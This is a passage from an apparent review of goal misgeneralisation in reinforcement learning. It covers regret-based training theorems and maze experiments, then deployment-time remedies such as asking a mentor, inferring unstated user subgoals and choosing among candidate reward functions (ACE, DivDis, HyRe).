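Theorem 1 covers training that stops within ε of the best average return, where returns range from 0 to 1. A share α of training levels are C-distinguishing, and this share rises to β at deployment. If α is no greater than ε, at least one policy that training could produce is optimal for the proxy and loses more than βC at deployment. The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy on every level. This policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

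If α and ε are both 0.01, C = 0.65 and all ten corridor goals are equally likely at deployment, then β is 0.5 and the loss is more than 0.325. The policy that always moves right loses 0.410. By the theorem, training may return such a policy, but it is not guaranteed to. With the same tolerance of 0.01, this policy remains acceptable until left-hand goals make up about 1.2% of training, above which its average training loss exceeds that tolerance.

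By Theorem 2, a policy within ε of the minimax regret is within ε of the best return under any deployment distribution over the same levels. If the policy can observe the level, some policy has zero regret on every level, so the minimax regret is 0 and a policy within ε of it has a worst-case regret of at most ε. Its regret at deployment cannot be higher than that. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best return under every possible distribution is within ε of the minimax regret.

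This approach is attractive mainly because the developer does not need to know what the proxy is. But the same ε is much harder to achieve, because it limits the loss on the worst level instead of the average loss. If the adversary finds only a distribution within η of the worst one, the guarantee weakens to ε + η. The guarantee also requires the reward to be correct on the levels that the adversary can use, and it covers only those levels. For example, an adversary restricted to levels with the goal on the right would never expose the policy that always moves right.

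The guarantee is weaker if the policy cannot see everything relevant about the level. Suppose the levels include the hidden target at +3 or −3, for which no policy can guarantee a regret below about 0.19. Minimax training then allows a regret of up to about 0.19 on every other goal too. For example, it would not correct a policy that took four moves instead of two to reach a correctly stated +2, for a regret of 0.171. The paper suggests refining the objective so that training keeps reducing the other regrets when the largest cannot fall further.

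### Why not maximise the worst-case return?

An adversary that instead chooses the levels with the lowest return fails when some levels are hard or impossible for every policy. If the corridor's goal space also included a cell beyond the wall, every policy would get 0 for that goal, so all policies would have the same worst-case return, including the one that always moves right. Regret avoids this problem because an unreachable goal has a regret of 0 for every policy, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

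This failure occurred in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. With most training distributions, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels that a return-minimising adversary stored, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The resulting policies did badly even on ordinary levels.

### The grid-world experiments

The main experiments used three tasks in randomly generated 13-by-13 mazes:

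- **Cheese in the corner.** This is a version of the cheese maze that Langosco and colleagues used. Non-distinguishing levels have the cheese in the top-left corner, and the proxy is to go there.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese and a dish are in the same place in non-distinguishing levels and usually apart in the others. The proxy is to go to the dish.
- **Keys and chests.** This is a version of their key-collecting game, with a proxy that rewards collecting keys as well as opening chests. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

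The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. The researchers then tested the policies on levels drawn from the distinguishing generator. They compared three training methods. Domain randomisation, the usual method, draws training levels from a fixed distribution. The other two favour high-regret levels. Prioritised level replay stores such levels when it comes across them and trains on them again. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could produce variants of a distinguishing level but could not create one from a non-distinguishing level.

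Both methods need an estimate of regret. A practical estimate is the highest return the policy has ever obtained on a level minus its current average return there. As an idealised alternative, the researchers used a search algorithm to calculate the best possible return exactly.

Domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid goal misgeneralisation in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. CoinRun agents needed about 2%, so no single share is safe for every task. All the regret-based methods were robust at 1% in the corner task. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

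Policies with low scores could still solve ordinary levels, and they often reached the proxy in levels that distinguished it from the intended goal. They had therefore learned the necessary skills but the wrong goal.

The regret-based methods did not always find a minimax policy. They had more trouble as distinguishing levels became rarer, because they could not store levels they had never encountered. When ACCEL's changes to levels could create distinguishing ones, it avoided misgeneralisation even if the original training distribution contained none. In tests with the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze, some policies did poorly when it was in certain positions.

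The clearest failure was in the key task, where ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The mouse was unlikely to obtain a high return by chance in levels with only three chests, so the highest recorded return was probably too low, which made the estimated regret too low as well. In the corridor, which is an extreme case, a policy that always moves right has never earned anything for goal −1. Its highest recorded return and its current average are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 1.

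Longer training only partly made up for the lack of better levels. In the dish task, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising at a share of 0.1% when trained beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not make it as robust as most regret-based methods were after 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long for the same number of training steps, because they also had to run the policy to estimate regret.

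The dish task also favoured the proxy by design. The policy's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When the input showed each position once, all the methods were somewhat robust, even at small shares. The experiments therefore measure how well each method overcomes a preference for the proxy, which will vary in strength between applications.

These agents saw the maze but never received a stated goal, because their task was always the same. The theorems also apply to goals that users state, since a goal can be part of the level, but the experiments did not test that case.

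### Does broader training always help?

Giving every goal the same frequency minimises the worst shift only among goals already in the data. Adding new situations is a separate change that can have its own drawbacks.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, studied the effect of training on states that an agent does not need for its training tasks. In their simplest example, an agent has to move to the centre of a cross. It has four training tasks, each starting at a different end of the cross and with a different background colour. An agent that trains only from these starts can learn to choose its move from the colour, because each colour always goes with the same move. Training from every end with every colour removes this link. In the experiment, an agent with ordinary training mastered all four tasks but failed on a new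 background, while one that also trained from the extra states could generalise to it.

The extra states can also make value estimates less accurate. The team trained a deep Q-network to navigate a grid of four rooms and added some random moves to its training data. As in Weltevrede's 2023 experiment with more exploration, the return improved noticeably only on new tasks, though the gain here was slight. But the network's value estimates moved further from the correct values. A random move can take the agent to a state where it has never tried the action its policy selects. The value update then relies on an untested estimate of that action's value.

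Their method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent does not learn from these steps, and treats the state where they end as its starting state. It then trains as usual from there, so it experiences the results of following its own policy from an unfamiliar state. With both learning algorithms tested in the four rooms, agents trained on 200 tasks did better on 200 new ones when they used Explore-Go, even though the exploratory steps counted towards the same total budget.

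Another method explored throughout training and tried a larger share of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go, but it had larger value errors and generalised less well. This suggests that accuracy matters as well as coverage, although Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not fully isolate or prove" the trade-off between the two.

The study also drew its training and test tasks from the same distribution, so it did not test goals from a region excluded from training. In a corridor with only right-hand training goals, Explore-Go would add new starting cells but no left-hand goals.

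There is also recent evidence on broader training that varies the dynamics, through properties such as mass and friction, rather than the goals. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks with five levels of variation in these properties, then tested the policies under conditions close to the standard ones and under shifted conditions. All three algorithms could benefit from varied training, and none benefited consistently more than the others. The effect depended on the task, the algorithm, the amount of variation and the test conditions.

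The shifted conditions were outside the two narrowest training ranges, partly outside the middle one, and inside the two broadest. Good results after the broadest training therefore show that the policy can handle conditions like those it was trained on, but not that it can extrapolate beyond them. Likewise, good results on goals that a developer adds to training don't show that the policy can generalise to goals unlike those in training.

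Training on a wider range of conditions can also reduce performance more when the dynamics are hidden than when the goal is stated, because hidden dynamics may force the policy to compromise between conditions. Stated goals don't force this compromise, but a fixed training budget still leaves less training for each goal as more are added.

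## Responding to unfamiliar goals at deployment

After training ends, the developer can no longer add goals, but the system can still gather information while it is in use. It can hand control to a more capable helper when a situation looks unfamiliar, or ask the user what they want. It can also keep several interpretations of its training reward and use new evidence to choose between them. Each approach takes someone's time, so it matters how much help the system needs as well as how much it gains.

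### Asking a mentor

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin could do better by asking for help. One agent trained with the coin at the end of every level, and a second, the mentor, trained with the coin in random places. On levels with a moved coin, the first agent measured its uncertainty at every step, and the mentor chose the action whenever that measure crossed a threshold.

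The team tried five measures: the probabilities of the agent's most likely action and of the action it had sampled, the network's raw scores for those two actions, and the entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions. They set the thresholds using the training levels. For example, an agent that asks whenever its highest probability is below the 20th percentile of the training values asks in about 20% of steps. The team compared methods at equal rates of asking over 1,000 levels. They did not subtract a penalty for asking, because the value of a mentor's time varies between applications.

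With all five measures, the agent got the coin more often than without help, even when it rarely asked for help. No measure was significantly better than the others. However, the agent asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. A policy with the wrong goal can still give one action a high probability. In the corridor, a policy that always moves right gives that action a probability of 1 for every goal, so no measure of this kind would make the agent ask for help with goal −3.

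Trinh and colleagues then used Deep SVDD, a method that learns what training observations look like and gives unusual ones a high score. It barely improved on the uncertainty measures when it used the raw game images, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better with the agent's internal features, but no better than an agent that asked for help at random with a fixed probability per step. Asking at random also significantly outperformed the uncertainty measures, probably because some random requests come early in the level, when the mentor can still steer the agent to the coin.

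To find out how much better the timing could be, the team trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the mentor should act. Both far outperformed every other method, and even the mentor acting alone. The controller that received the game image requested help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the first agent's internal features requested help in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to do so near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin, so no detector based on them can identify that the coin has moved.

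With a goal-conditioned policy, another check is to compare the stated goal with the training goals. If the training goals were +1 to +5, then −3 is new, even if the policy acts confidently. This check would miss a change of goal that isn't stated, and it wouldn't flag an instruction such as "get the coin" that was the same in every training level.

### When to ask, and how often

A later, broader benchmark, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 such methods in 19 environments, including video games and robot manipulation. For each step under the mentor's control, it deducts α times the mentor's average reward per step, so an agent that hands over the whole task receives about zero reward at α = 1. The benchmark scores each method over a range of α values.

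The developer must choose the threshold for asking the mentor for help without access to the mentor or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulated deployment on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as its mentor. This requires an estimate of how badly the fully trained agent will do at deployment. They also excluded environments where they could not make the simulation similar enough to the test.

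No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. In ten environments, a controller trained under the test conditions did substantially better than the best practical method. The CoinRun test here moved from easy levels to hard ones, so it measured help with missing skills rather than with a wrong goal. Uncertainty should signal missing skills better than it signals a wrong goal, and simple thresholds came close to the best possible result in a few environments, including a key-and-door puzzle on a larger grid than in training.

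Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, any algorithm either constantly asks a mentor for help or is nearly certain to make an irreparable mistake. The agent can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of policies that is learnable when mistakes are harmless.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result from avoiding disaster to earning reward. The agent can measure how similar two states are, and what it learned in one state applies less reliably to less similar states. It asks its mentor for help in states unlike any it knows. Over T steps, the number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor both grow more slowly than T, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

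This can take a very long time. The bound on the lost reward grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. At that rate, halving the average loss per step takes 16 times as many steps if n is 1, and about four million times as many if n is 10. The guarantee also depends on a suitable measure of similarity. Moving the coin in CoinRun changes only a few pixels but can reverse the correct action, so a measure based on pixels would treat two very different situations as similar.

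### Finding out what the user left unsaid

A user may state a goal correctly but leave out something that seems too obvious to mention. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist, who doesn't know about the metro, expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre on the way. A metro route reaches the museum but skips both.

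The method looks for bottlenecks, which are states that every successful route must pass through. It assumes that any unstated subgoal is a bottleneck in the user's model of the task, since the user would otherwise have had a reason to mention it. The robot has its own model of the task and a set of models that the user might have. It can also ask whether a particular state is a subgoal. The procedure is:

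1. For each possible user model, find the states that no successful route can avoid. These are the candidate subgoals.
2. Using the robot's own model, work out which candidates it can visit together on the way to the goal.
3. Ask about candidates one at a time. Stop when the robot can visit all those that the user has not ruled out, or when the user has confirmed a set that it cannot visit together.

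Suppose the candidates are a bridge, a cathedral and a park. If one route can include all three, the robot takes it without asking anything. If the bridge is closed, the robot only needs to ask whether the tourist cares about the bridge. If not, it can visit the other two; otherwise, no acceptable route exists. If the bridge is open but a route can include only one of the cathedral and the park, the robot asks whether the tourist cares about the cathedral, and asks about the park only if the answer is yes. If yes and no are equally likely, the robot asks 1.5 questions on average in this last case, compared with three if it asked about everything.

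Tulli and colleagues choose the questions by solving a second MDP whose states record the answers so far and whose actions are questions. They prove that the solution minimises the expected number of questions, assuming that each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The robot ends up either with a policy that visits every unstated subgoal whenever it reaches the final goal, or with proof that no such policy exists. If actions have random effects, the policy may still fail to reach the final goal.

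The team tested the method on simulated users in four kinds of grid world. On 4 × 4 grids, a robot using it asked between 2.0 and 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for a robot that asked about every candidate. On 8 × 8 grids, it asked about 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three environments but saved no questions in the fourth, which had few candidates. One stage of the computation took more than five minutes on these small grids. Each configuration had only three trials, and some of the differences on 6 × 6 grids were not statistically significant.

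The guarantee fails if the set of possible user models omits the real one or the user answers incorrectly. The method also never asks about a wish that is not a bottleneck in any of the models. For example, a tourist who knows several routes but prefers the scenic one would have to say so without being asked.

### Keeping several candidate rewards

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm called ACE to recover both goals that fit the training levels of *CoinRun*, getting the coin and going right. After training on ordinary levels, the agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, recording images from the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions. To decide which was correct, a person looked at an image that scored highly under each one and chose between them.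 The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 further levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of rightward moves and jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose a candidate | 71.7% |

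The third agent received no human feedback. It averaged the candidates and so pursued both the coin and the end of the level, which is a reasonable compromise when the two don't conflict much. The fourth agent also turned back for a coin it had jumped over, in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall.

This is good evidence that a single answer can correct a goal, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The comparison does not include an agent trained with the true reward on the new levels, so it is unclear how many misses came from the goal and how many from the difficulty of the levels. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to check. Kahn (2023) reports in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* that Armstrong, a co-founder of the company that owns ACE, saw good progress with half as many new levels.

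### The price of each extra candidate

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a related method for classifying images and text, and gives a formula for the feedback it needs. DivDis trains a network with several outputs, called heads. Every head has to fit the training labels, but training also makes the heads' predictions on unlabelled deployment examples as independent of each other as possible. A person then labels a few of those examples, and the developer keeps the most accurate head.

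With N heads and randomly chosen examples, the number of labels that is enough to find the best head with probability at least 1 − δ is

m = 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ²

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. For 95% confidence, this gives:

| Candidates | Labels if Δ = 0.5 | Labels if Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 877 |
| 4 | 41 | 1,016 |
| 100 | 67 | 1,659 |

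Extra candidates therefore require relatively few extra labels. Doubling their number adds about 5.5 labels when the gap is 0.5, or 139 when it is 0.1. Most of the feedback is needed to tell similar candidates apart. Choosing examples with the most disagreement between heads greatly reduces the number of labels needed, and in one experiment a single label was enough. In the ideal case, where every answer is correct and eliminates half the remaining candidates, three answers are enough to choose among eight candidates.

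In one test, the training photographs always showed waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, ordinary training achieved 7% accuracy, while DivDis with two heads and 16 labels achieved 82%. But feedback cannot be used to select an interpretation that none of the heads has learned. In another test, each picture combined four small images, any of which predicted the label. With four heads, the best accuracy using the hardest of the four images was 53%, barely above the 50% from guessing, although 69% was possible.

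HyRe, a newer method, weights the candidates instead of choosing one. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) applies it to reward models, which score language models' answers according to people's preferences. HyRe gives each head a weight proportional to exp(−L), where L is the number of mistakes the head makes on the user's examples. If one of two heads gets three examples right and the other gets all three wrong, their weights are 95% and 5%. A hundred heads add only 0.03% to the size of a model with two billion parameters, and the method needs no further training.

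With five examples or fewer per user or task, HyRe improved accuracy by 20% across 32 personalisation tasks. When used to adapt a general reward model to judge harmlessness, HyRe raised accuracy from 51% to 58%, still short of the 73% reached by a model trained specifically for harmlessness.

### Missing skills and wrong goals

A corridor policy may fail to reach −3 because it has never learned to move left, or because it can move either way but responds to the goal −3 by going to +3.

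A mentor can help both policies, because the mentor supplies the actions, but the second policy is less likely to ask for help in time, since it acts confidently. The help may also have no lasting effect. The CoinRun agent did not learn from its mentor's actions, so it would have needed the same help in the next level.

Asking about the goal helps only an agent that can act on the answer. The robot in the museum example has a model of the city and can plan a route through any reachable place. Neither corridor policy can plan this way, and both have already received the correct goal. Confirming that the user wants −3 would not teach the first policy to move left or stop the second from going right.

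Candidate rewards are most useful to the second policy, because one answer can rule out "go to the cell that distance to the right" and the policy can already move left. The first policy still has to practise moving left after the correct reward is chosen. The ACE agent had 100,000 steps of such practice, so its improvement may reflect new skills as well as a corrected goal.
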